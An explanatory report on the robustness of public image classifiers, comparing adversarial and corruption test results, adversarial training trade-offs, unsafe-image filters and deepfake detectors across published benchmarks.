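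More accurate models make fewer errors, and a smaller share of those errors are severe. Confusion between similar categories accounts for up to 88% of the remaining errors on living things and up to 50% on manufactured objects. So ResNet-50 gets 24% of pictures wrong, but not all of those answers are absurd. Many would not matter for sorting holiday photographs, though mistaking one mushroom for another could be dangerous for someone who plans to eat it.

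Label errors can't explain the failures under attack. ResNet-50 gains about seven points from the revised labels on clean images, whereas AutoAttack removes nearly all of an ordinary model's correct answers. The attack results may still overstate how serious the failures are, because changing a model's answer from one breed of terrier to another counts as a complete success. Such changes are probably among the easiest to cause, but Peychev and colleagues' percentages don't show how common they are under attack, because those percentages come from unattacked images.

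### Which comparisons hold up

Changing the test can change which model looks best. Hesse and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.64 between their two attack protocols across all 326 models, so the rankings agree broadly but differ in many places. The study combines its nine measures into an overall score. None of the top five models had adversarial training when the score used FGSM and PGD to measure adversarial robustness, but all of the top five did when it used AutoAttack.

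Much of this reversal comes from how the overall score is calculated. The score is a weighted average of how many standard deviations a model is above or below the mean on each of the nine measures. Under AutoAttack, almost all the models have similarly low robustness, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.03. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B with a relative robustness of 0.73 is therefore about 23 standard deviations above the mean. Adversarial robustness has only one eighteenth of the total weight, but this result contributes about 1.3 of the model's overall score of 1.45. Under FGSM and PGD, the average adversarially trained model is only about three standard deviations above the mean, which adds less than 0.2 to its score.

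Hesse and colleagues see this as a reason not to use AutoAttack in their ranking. They also cite earlier criticism that its altered images are easy to detect. That could help a company that runs a detector in front of its classifier, but a downloaded classifier doesn't normally include one. AutoAttack is the better guide to how easily an attacker could fool the model itself.

The budget can also change which of two models does better. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of ResNet-152, adversarially trained against changes of up to 4/255 and 16/255. At 4/255, the first had a robust accuracy of 46.7% and the second 41.0%, but at 8/255 the second did better. Even at a fixed budget, the ranking can depend on the attack. The second ResNet-152 beat a smaller ResNet-101 by 2.3 points under PGD but lost to it by 1.2 points under AutoAttack, though differences this small could be due to chance.

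Some large differences between models remain when the test changes. Adversarially trained models are far more robust than ordinary ones under both of Hesse and colleagues' protocols. Their comparison of convolutional networks with transformers is less reliable. The AutoAttack averages they print for the two groups, 0.11 and 0.20, are identical to the averages for FGSM and PGD, which suggests a copying error.

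Smaller differences are meaningful only if the tester used the same attack, budget, images and labels for both models. RobustBench meets most of these conditions for ImageNet by running AutoAttack at 4/255 on a fixed set of 5,000 images. But it lets each model keep its own image size and cropping, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attacks not fully comparable. A 384×384 image has almost three times as many values to change as a 224×224 image, and cropping can remove part of the object before the model processes it. A user choosing between two models with similar results should therefore prepare the images the same way for both, if both models allow it, or test each with the settings it will have in use.

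## Do popularity, accuracy or training method predict fewer failures?

Clean accuracy is a hub user's best guide to how well a classifier handles damaged or unfamiliar photographs, but it is of little use for predicting how well one resists deliberate attacks. Popularity is a poor guide to both. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, prevents many failures under attack but usually makes the model worse on ordinary pictures.

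### Popularity

The AI Risk Database's three heavily downloaded but low-ranking classifiers are only anecdotal evidence. Hesse and colleagues provide slightly better evidence. They reported the ranks of six especially popular models that missed the top five on QUBA, their overall quality score. The columns for corrupted images and unfamiliar pictures show relative robustness.

| Model | Rank of 326 | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images | Unfamiliar pictures | Weights (millions) |
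|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2, base size | 8 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 87 |
| DINOv2, base size | 25 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 90 |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised | 84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 86 |
| ViT-B/16 | 124 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 86 |
| ResNet-50 | 214 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 25 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 243 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 427 |

Four of the six models are in the better half of the collection, so popular models are not generally bad. But ResNet-50, one of the most widely used, ranks 214th. It dates from 2016, so its popularity may mostly reflect how long people have had to adopt it. Hesse and colleagues did not compare ranks with download counts, and six hand-picked models are not enough to show whether popularity predicts fewer failures.

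A low rank doesn't always mean frequent failures, because of how the score works:

QUBA = [w₁(s₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + w₉(s₉ − μ₉)/σ₉] ÷ (w₁ + … + w₉)

Here s is the model's result on one measure, μ and σ are that measure's mean and standard deviation across the collection (excluding the top and bottom 10%), and w is the measure's weight. Clean accuracy, calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy), evenness across categories and model size each have a weight of 1. Reliance on objects rather than backgrounds and reliance on shape rather than texture each have a weight of ½, and the three kinds of robustness each have a weight of ⅓. Together, the robustness results make up a sixth of the total weight, the same as model size.

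CLIP-L/14 ranks low mainly because it is large and poorly calibrated. It mislabels about 42% of corrupted images, while ViT-B/16, which ranks 119 places higher, mislabels about 47%. A user who cared only about blurred photographs would be wrong to reject CLIP because of its rank. ResNet-50 ranks in the bottom half even though its small size and good calibration help its score.

### Clean accuracy

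More accurate models tend to be more robust. Hesse and colleagues found positive, statistically significant correlations between clean accuracy and relative robustness to unfamiliar kinds of images and to adversarial attacks.

In the ARES-Bench scores published by Liu and colleagues, ranking the 36 models without adversarial training by clean accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by their results on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. The correlation is about 0.98 for ObjectNet, which contains photographs with random backgrounds and angles. These correlations are partly automatic, because a model that recognises more clean images has more correct answers to keep, but that doesn't matter to a user who wants the fewest errors.

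Small differences in accuracy are much less useful for predicting failures. An ordinary ViT-L labels 75.2% of clean images correctly, and an ordinary ResNet-50 labels 75.9%. The ViT-L does better on corrupted images, with a mean corruption error of 64.6 against 76.7, but it labels 11.2% of ObjectNet correctly against the ResNet-50's 17.9%. When two models are within a point or two of each other in accuracy, the kind of image they will be used on matters more than which model scores higher.

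Hesse and colleagues' positive correlation between accuracy and resistance to attack has little practical value, since AutoAttack leaves almost every ordinary model below 10% accuracy. It can also mislead, because a user who sorted a hub by accuracy would pass over the models most likely to withstand an attack. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues suggested that accuracy and resistance to attack may conflict. Both can be true, because better designs and more data can improve accuracy and robustness together across a collection, while adversarial training makes a particular network more robust but less accurate.

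### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training makes the loss small on the training images, while adversarial training makes it small on the worst permitted version of each image. Liu and colleagues write this as a minimax problem:

min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ of L(x′, y; w) ], subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The inner part is the attacker's problem, and the outer part adjusts the weights w to lower the average resulting loss over the training data (E denotes this average).

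Liu and colleagues approximate the inner part with three steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. For each batch of images, the computer attacks the current model, calculates the loss on the altered images and adjusts the weights. It repeats the attack for every batch because alterations that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones. Each update takes about four gradient calculations instead of one, so training requires several times as much computation. Liu and colleagues therefore trained only some of their networks this way.

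The table shows results for five of them under AutoAttack at 4/255, on 1,000 images.

| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 34.1% | 49% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.4% | 46.7% | 35% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 22% |

Swin-L still mislabels 38% of the attacked images, but ordinary models mislabel about 97% on average under what was probably the same attack.

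Training details also affect robustness. Liu and colleagues first trained a Swin-S without extra techniques and got a robust accuracy of 48.7%. Adding random distortions to the training images raised it to 49.7%, and blending pairs of images and their labels (Mixup) raised it to 54.9%. Two more adjustments brought it to 55.6%. The 6.9-point gain is slightly larger than the gap between this Swin-S and the much bigger Swin-L. Someone who sees "adversarially trained" on a model card therefore still needs a test result to judge how robust the model is.

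### What it costs

Adversarial training makes most networks worse at recognising ordinary photographs. The table shows the percentage of images that three of Liu and colleagues' networks labelled correctly after ordinary training (left of each arrow) and after adversarial training (right). The last row shows mean corruption error instead, for which lower is better.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-L |
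|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 75.9 → 66.1 | 75.8 → 73.4 | 84.3 → 78.1 |
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 63.3 → 53.0 | 61.6 → 60.4 | 74.2 → 66.2 |
| Random backgrounds and angles (ObjectNet) | 17.9 → 9.1 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 27.1 → 17.7 |
| Difficult viewpoints (ImageNet-V) | 12.5 → 7.5 | 13.3 → 9.4 | 22.0 → 12.8 |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 35.4 → 40.3 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 53.5 → 59.4 |
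| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 23.0 → 21.8 | 23.7 → 35.7 | 40.1 → 45.1 |
| Restyled pictures (Stylized-ImageNet) | 7.4 → 13.2 | 10.9 → 22.2 | 23.9 → 25.2 |
| Corrupted images (mean corruption error) | 76.7 → 84.7 | 65.7 → 63.4 | 44.6 → 59.3 |

Adversarially trained networks mostly do better on art, sketches and restyled pictures, probably because they rely more on shape. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 of them with ordinary versions of the same networks and found that they based 72% of their decisions on shape rather than texture, compared with 29% for the ordinary versions. Relying on shape apparently doesn't help with objects seen from unusual angles, such as a chair from underneath.

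ViT-B loses the least and gains the most. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adversarial examples act as extra training data, which this design needs more than others do. The ordinary ViT-B in the table is also a weak baseline. A version pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset does better than the adversarially trained one on every row, so it is the better choice for a user who doesn't expect attacks.

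*VanillaBench* gives a broader estimate of how much clean accuracy robust models lose. On average, the 30 robust ImageNet models on RobustBench have a clean accuracy 8.5 points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a closely related design. The differences range from 20.5 points below to 0.4 points above. Papers on robust models rarely report this comparison, so a user who sees a clean accuracy of 75% has to look up the ordinary version to know how much accuracy was lost.

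Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary ConvNeXt-L labels 84% of clean images and 3% of attacked images correctly, and the adversarially trained version labels 78% and 60% correctly. If all errors are equally bad, the adversarially trained model is better only when attackers alter more than about a tenth of the images. They are unlikely to alter that many in a holiday photo album. They might do so with images sent to a filter for banned content, where a single successful attack could also do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

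### The current RobustBench leaders

The top entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. It correctly labels 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images under attack within the leaderboard's budget of 8/255.

The second entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. It is the same network with an added operation called MeanSparse, which removes small variations in the network's internal features. However, an attack adapted to that operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. MeanSparse seemed to improve the network by about 1.6 points under AutoAttack, but the lowest known accuracies show no improvement.

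*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a Swin-L network first on the ImageNet leaderboard. *VanillaBench* reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80% for a Swin-L with MeanSparse. That model may rank lower for the same reason as on CIFAR-10. Its AutoAttack accuracy is close to the 62.3% that Liu and colleagues reported for their Swin-L in 2023, though they used a smaller sample of images. Even the best public ImageNet models probably still misclassify more than a third of images under attack.

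### Training data and model size

A user can often find out what data a model was trained on. Hesse and colleagues compared matched groups of models that differed in their training. The last three columns show relative robustness.

| Change in training | Models per group | Clean accuracy | Corrupted images | Unfamiliar pictures | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: ImageNet-1k → ImageNet-21k | 14 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
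| Transformers: ImageNet-1k → ImageNet-21k | 16 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Ordinary → self-supervised, then fully trained on ImageNet-1k | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Ordinary → self-supervised, with only the final layer trained on labels | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.08 → 0.06 |
| Ordinary → vision-language | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

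More data helps with corrupted images, though the gain is close to statistically significant only for transformers. Self-supervised training helps most when the developer then trains the whole network on labelled images. Vision-language models do better on drawings and other styles, but not on corrupted images. None of these methods helps much against AutoAttack, so none can replace adversarial training.

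In ARES-Bench, pre-training on ImageNet-21k raises ViT-L's average score over ten image sets from 35.4% to 57.4%, and ConvNeXt-L's from 51.0% to 57.4%. Hesse and colleagues found that transformers were more robust on average than convolutional networks of similar size, but they advise caution because the two groups also differed in other ways. The equal scores in ARES-Bench suggest that a modern convolutional network with enough data can match a transformer on natural changes.

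*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on six kinds of altered image: random colour changes, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric mask, manipulations with objects from another dataset, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The paper calls all six black-box attacks, but most are fixed or random changes that aren't chosen to make the model fail. The results are therefore better evidence of how models handle corrupted or unfamiliar pictures than of how they handle a determined attacker.

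The average attack success rate was lowest for DINOv2-G, a self-supervised model with 1.1 billion weights, at 10.3%. ResNet-50's was close to 50%. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted two formulas to the results:

success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(number of training images)

success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of weights)

Success rates are about 3 points lower for models trained on ten times as much data, and about 13 points lower for models with ten times as many weights. Bigger models are usually trained on more data, so each estimate partly reflects both factors. When the team fitted the two together, the effect of a tenfold increase in data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of a tenfold increase in size stayed at 12.5 points.

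DINOv2-G does much better than either formula predicts. Based on its 142 million training images, one formula predicts about 30%; based on its size, the other predicts about 20%. Zimmerli and colleagues credit its carefully selected training data, and point out that two SigLIP models needed roughly 155 times as many images to come close. This is plausible, but DINOv2 was also trained with a different method from the SigLIP models, so the selection of images may not be the only cause.

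The team also trained three ResNet-50s on pictures with geometric masks. The models became robust to masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Training on altered images may therefore protect a model only against changes similar to those in its training images.

### Do resistance to attack and to corruption go together?

If classifiers that handled blurred and noisy pictures well also withstood adversarial attacks, a user could run a quick test with such pictures and skip the attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two kinds of robustness are closely linked.

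Their argument starts with a simple classifier whose boundary between right and wrong answers is a flat plane. Suppose random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value makes the classifier wrong a fraction μ of the time. The ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and for 1% it gives about −2.33. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier is wrong on 1% of noisy images, the nearest error is therefore at a distance of 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The same noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a distance of 5.5. The nearest adversarial example is thus about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is, because an attacker can choose changes that add up, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

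Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors in several networks were about as far away as the formula predicts. They also found adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 model better on corrupted images overall, especially blurred ones, but much worse on foggy and low-contrast ones. At the most severe contrast setting, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model. The formula covers only random noise, so it doesn't predict an improvement in fog.

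Hesse and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant correlation between adversarial and corruption robustness across their 326 models (p = 0.84). The correlation was negative among convolutional networks and positive among transformers. When they used only models similar to those in ARES-Bench, they found a positive correlation of 0.65.

Some of the disagreement may come from suspect scores for the A1, A2 and A3 models. These models score high under attack but very low on corrupted images, which would push the correlation down. Many of them are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k, the only training dataset for which convolutional networks show the negative correlation.

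The results also depend on whether the models differ in architecture or in training. Among the 12 networks that Liu and colleagues adversarially trained for their main comparison, those with higher robust accuracy also did better on ImageNet-C, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. Larger and more modern networks did better on both. But adversarial training made corruption results worse for nearly every network they tested, with ViT the main exception. A good score on blurred pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model resists attacks, and a robust model from RobustBench may be a bad choice for driving in fog.

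### Robust models and human categories

Adversarial training stops small changes to an image from altering a model's answer. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also makes models categorize objects more as people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently put in different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two categories for a share of the 1,008 resulting pictures.

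Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to target it, about the same as guessing. People's answers matched the majority choice of the other participants at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be close to 50%, because a person who agreed with one of the two targeted models always disagreed with the other. None of the four did clearly better than the rest, which is more informative than the average. In a simulation, a model with human-like categories would have agreed with people about 86% of the time.

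Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, none of which they had used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were unusual by design, so these figures don't show how often robust models mislabel ordinary photographs. The team tested no ordinary classifiers, so the results also can't show whether adversarial training makes a model agree with people more or less. Among the 17 models, agreement with people had no significant correlation with clean accuracy, resistance to attack or size, though with so few models the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

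## How do public classifiers built for one task fare?

Most independent tests use general classifiers that sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but many of the classifiers people download are built for one task, such as blocking explicit pictures. These do no better than general classifiers when tested. One standard attack made five public filters for unsafe images mislabel almost every picture they had previously labeled correctly. Public detectors of AI-generated images did little better than guessing on pictures from social media.

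### What people download

Hugging Face publishes a download count for every model on its hub. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the count covers the previous 30 days. It measures file retrievals, so a server that fetches a model every time it starts is counted each time, while someone who downloads the model once and uses it for years is counted once.

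The table gives counts for seven image classifiers in 2026. The April figures come from techfordev, an unofficial copy of Hugging Face's data, and the February figure comes from Cloudsmith's *Top 10 most popular LLM models on Hugging Face* (2026). The other figures come directly from Hugging Face.

| Classifier | Task | Downloads in the previous 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| nsfw_image_detection | Flag explicit pictures | 45.7 million (March), 35.8 million (April), 6.2 million (June) |
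| fairface_age_image_detection | Estimate a person's age group | 43.5 million (February), 18.6 million (March), 7.1 million (April) |
| MobileNetV3-Small | ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 16.2 million (April), 22.9 million (July) |
| Google's ViT-B/16 | ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 3.9 million (March) |
| vit-base-nsfw-detector | Flag explicit pictures | 1.3 million (May) |
| Microsoft's ResNet-50 | ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 306,000 (May) |
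| deepfake_vs_real_image_detection | Detect AI-made or manipulated pictures | 46,000 (March) |

The first three appear to have been the most downloaded image classifiers in April, and two of them are built for a single task. But download counts vary too much to support a fixed ranking. Monthly downloads of the explicit-image filter fell by almost 90% between March and June, probably because a few large automated users stopped fetching the file, since millions of people are unlikely to have stopped downloading it within three months.

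Convenience may also explain the position of some of the general models. According to Hugging Face's *Image Classification*, the company's software loads Google's ViT-B/16 if a user doesn't name a model. MobileNetV3-Small has 2.55 million weights, about a tenth as many as ResNet-50, so it runs on cheap hardware. Its training recipe resembles A2, one of the three recipes whose models had suspiciously low scores on corrupted images, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for mobilenetv3_small_100.lamb_in1k*.

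The self-reported results for the two popular single-purpose models differ greatly. Falconsai reports 98.0% accuracy on the model card for its *nsfw_image_detection*. The card's timing figures imply a test on 16,000 images, a fifth of the 80,000 in Falconsai's private dataset, so the filter made about 314 mistakes. Falconsai doesn't say how many of those were explicit pictures the filter missed and how many were harmless pictures it flagged. The test images probably came from the same collection as the training images, so accuracy may be lower on pictures from elsewhere.

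The Hugging Face user dima806 reports an accuracy of about 59% for their age classifier at the top of its model card, where people can see it before downloading the model. The model correctly classified 80% of children aged three to nine, but only 42% of people aged 10 to 19 (460 of 1,086). A website that relied on it to keep out teenagers would probably let many of them in.

### Filters for unsafe images

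Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest independent test of public filters, *UnsafeBench*. They searched a collection of web images and a gallery of AI-generated images for 158 phrases related to violence, hate, sex, self-harm and seven other kinds of content that an OpenAI policy prohibited. After removing images they couldn't judge, they had 10,146, about half from each source. Of these, 4,048 were unsafe.

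Two team members labelled each picture separately, and a third labelled the ones they disagreed on. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score includes pictures they later removed, so they may have agreed more on the rest. Even so, some of the filters' apparent errors must be pictures that reasonable people would label differently.

The team tested five conventional filters: Q16, MultiHeaded, SD_Filter, NSFW_Detector and NudeNet. The first four use CLIP to convert a picture into numbers, then use those numbers to classify it as safe or unsafe. NudeNet's makers trained it on labelled pictures without building on a general-purpose model. The team also made filters from three vision-language models by asking each whether a picture was safe: LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which have public weights, and GPT-4V, a commercial model from OpenAI.

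Qu and colleagues reported F1 scores, which combine two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged pictures that are truly unsafe, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe pictures that the filter flags:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The four conventional filters that cover sexual content scored from 0.62 to 0.79 on it, and GPT-4V scored 0.85. Three of the four did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. SD_Filter, for example, scored 0.83 on real pictures and 0.73 on AI-generated ones. The fourth, MultiHeaded, was trained on AI-generated pictures and did better on them, scoring 0.82 compared with 0.69 on real ones. Filters therefore seem to do best on the kind of picture they were trained on, so it would help users to know which kind that was.

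Hateful images were much harder to classify. Q16 had the best score, at 0.53. It missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless ones. GPT-4V scored 0.42, missing only 14.4% of hateful images but wrongly flagging 42.5% of harmless ones.

Which filter is better depends on how common hateful pictures are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose a website receives 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are hateful, and the error rates stay the same.

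| Filter | Hateful pictures missed | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 306 | 16,434 |
| GPT-4V | 144 | 42,075 |

GPT-4V catches 162 more hateful pictures but wrongly flags 25,641 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if missing a hateful picture is at least 158 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That weighting might be reasonable if a flag only sends a picture to a moderator and the site has enough moderators, but it would be hard to defend if a flag automatically deleted the picture and suspended whoever posted it.

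The false alarms would probably be less frequent on a real website. The harmless pictures in the test came from searches for unsafe content, so many of them must look suspicious, unlike most holiday photographs.

F1 scores also depend on the share of pictures that are unsafe, so a test score doesn't apply to a website where unsafe pictures are much rarer. The published figures imply that about 16% of the pictures in the hate test were hateful. If only 1% were hateful and Q16's error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the pictures it flagged would be hateful, and its F1 score would drop from 0.53 to about 0.08.

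### The same filters under attack

Qu and colleagues then ran white-box attacks on the seven filters whose weights they could use. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, which is about 2.6/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, smaller than the usual 4/255 for ImageNet. For each filter, they drew three random samples of 500 pictures that it had originally classified correctly. "Robust accuracy" in this study is 100% minus the attack success rate, so it excludes pictures the filter misclassified before the attack.

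The tests used random noise and three deliberate attacks: FGSM with one step, and PGD and DeepFool with up to 100 steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The table shows the percentage of real pictures still classified correctly, and the last column is the average for the three attacks.

| Filter | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Published average | Average without noise |
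|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 100.0 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 29.9 | 6.6 |
| SD_Filter | 100.0 | 60.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.3 | 21.7 |
| Q16 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 41.7 | 22.3 |
| MultiHeaded | 100.0 | 70.7 | 0.1 | 32.1 | 50.7 | 34.3 |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9 | 60.3 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 | 34.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 | 56.3 | 41.9 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 45.8 | 72.5 | 65.1 |

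The study's headline scores for conventional filters, which range from 0.29 to 0.51 across real and AI-generated pictures, greatly overstate the filters' resistance to attack. The result for random noise counts for a quarter of each average, and that noise changed almost none of these filters' answers. Under the PGD attack alone, the conventional filters kept at most 0.3% of their correct answers on either kind of picture. They are about as fragile as ordinary ImageNet models, even though an attack can push a filter towards only one wrong label, compared with 999 for an ImageNet model.

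The two vision-language models resisted the attacks better. But DeepFool lowered their results more than PGD did with the same budget and step limit, so PGD must have missed some errors. A better attack would probably lower both models' results further. Strangely, random noise also changed more than 5% of LLaVA's answers but almost none of the simpler filters' answers. LLaVA may have been close to a wrong answer on some pictures even without noise.

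The team concluded from NudeNet's poor results that filters built on large pre-trained models are more robust. That is plausible for weak attacks, but NudeNet was the only filter without such a model, and the four filters built on CLIP failed just as completely under PGD.

All of the seven filters except InstructBLIP were less robust on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. Under the FGSM attack, Q16 kept 49.7% of its correct answers on real pictures and 31.3% on generated ones. The filters tended to be less confident about generated pictures, so a smaller change was enough to alter their answers.

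The team's replacement, a version of LLaVA fine-tuned on the UnsafeBench pictures, kept 92.6% of its correct answers under PGD on held-out pictures and 88.6% on a separate set of AI-generated ones. These would be remarkable results for a model trained without adversarial examples, but the developers ran the tests themselves and used the same attacks that seem to have missed errors in the original LLaVA. An outsider should repeat the tests with stronger attacks before anyone relies on the figures.

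Falconsai's filter was not among the eight classifiers in the study. It is a fine-tuned ViT-B/16. In the study by Hesse and colleagues, that design mislabelled at least 85% of ImageNet pictures under the more damaging of two simple attacks, so the filter would probably do poorly against a capable attacker.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

People often use detectors to decide whether a picture is real, but the picture may come from a generator that didn't exist when the detector was trained. Websites also compress and resize uploads, which can remove the faint traces that detectors rely on.

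Studies of detectors usually report AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with an AUC of 0.75 ranks such a pair in the wrong order a quarter of the time.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested public detectors on images, video and audio shared on social media in 2024. The image set has 759 real pictures and 1,191 fakes. No public model used as published scored above 0.58 for any of the three media. For image detectors, the average AUC was 45% lower than on the academic datasets their developers had used.

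Training on some of the new material helped only a little. According to *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), three fine-tuned public models reached 61% to 69% accuracy, while the best commercial detector reached 82%. Fakes make up 61% of the image set, so a program that labeled every image fake would also be about 61% accurate.

In the same paper, a simple public detector improved from 63% to 81% after the authors reworked it. That is one point short of the commercial detector, a gap that could easily be chance with fewer than 2,000 pictures. But the authors also measured the improvement themselves, on a public dataset whose weaknesses they could study. The result is good evidence that public detectors can do better on these pictures, but weaker evidence of how this one would do on future fakes.

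#### New generators

Social media pictures differ from laboratory pictures in several ways at once, so these results can't show how much of the drop comes from newer generators. *REALIS* (2026) isolates that cause better because it compares different groups of fakes against the same real pictures, so any difference in scores between groups must come from the fakes. The average AUC was 0.87 on its validation images and 0.86 on its test images, but fell to 0.75 for a group of "Expert" generators with public weights and 0.74 for proprietary ones.

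Those averages include detectors that the team fine-tuned on the dataset. Detectors used as published did worse, averaging 0.72 in the easier of two conditions and 0.54 in the harder one. The fine-tuned detectors averaged 0.87 and 0.65, so recent training data helps but doesn't remove the problem.

Old generators can also defeat a detector. *DetectZoo* (2026) tested public detectors on pictures from several generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. The detectors had also trained on GAN pictures, so this should have been a fairly easy test. PatchCraft was 99.6% accurate on pictures from one GAN and 65.5% on pictures from another. FreqNet's accuracy was 90.4% and 52.1% on the same two. FatFormer did much better, with at least 98% on all five GANs in this comparison:

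| Detector | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LGrad | 52.1% | 68.9% |
| FreqNet | 52.1% | 90.4% |
| CNNSpot | 55.4% | 88.2% |
| PatchCraft | 65.5% | 99.6% |
| UniFD | 86.4% | 90.7% |
| NPR | 91.5% | 99.6% |
| FatFormer | 98.4% | 99.9% |

Some of the worst accuracies come from a badly placed cut-off. CNNSpot was only 55.4% accurate on one GAN, yet its average precision, which measures how well it ranked fakes above real pictures, was 0.92. Most fakes scored higher than most real pictures, but not high enough to pass the cut-off. A user with a few hundred labelled pictures of the right kind could move the cut-off and remove many of the errors. This wouldn't help with a detector whose AUC is 0.54, because its scores barely distinguish fakes from real pictures.

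#### Compression and resizing

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measured the effect of compression alone. The test used 800 real pictures and 700 fakes from seven generators, each resaved as a JPEG at quality 70 and at quality 50. One of the detectors rebuilds each picture with part of an image generator and measures how much the copy differs from the original. At quality 50, its AUC fell from 0.825 to 0.776 when one network measured the difference, but rose from 0.740 to 0.762 when another did.

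These changes are much smaller than the drops on social media pictures. Replacing one component reversed the effect, so a label such as "robust to compression" means little without the exact software settings.

The pictures came from GenImage, a dataset with a known compression bias that makes results on compressed images harder to interpret. If the real pictures in a dataset are compressed and the fakes are not, a detector can score well by recognising compression, but it would then fail on a website that compresses everything. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) points out GenImage's bias and corrects for it by compressing all the generated pictures.

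Poor image quality seems to affect other detectors more. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark from the company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality caused most public detectors to fail. Its authors were evaluating their own detection system, so they had some reason to stress the failings of others, but the finding fits the results from social media.

#### Deliberate attacks

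A detector is a neural network like any other classifier, and publishing its weights gives an attacker the same advantages. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites research in which adversarial changes defeated detectors that did well on unaltered pictures. People who spread fakes have a motive to attack detectors, so a detector's accuracy on pictures from cooperative sources can greatly overstate how well it works against them.

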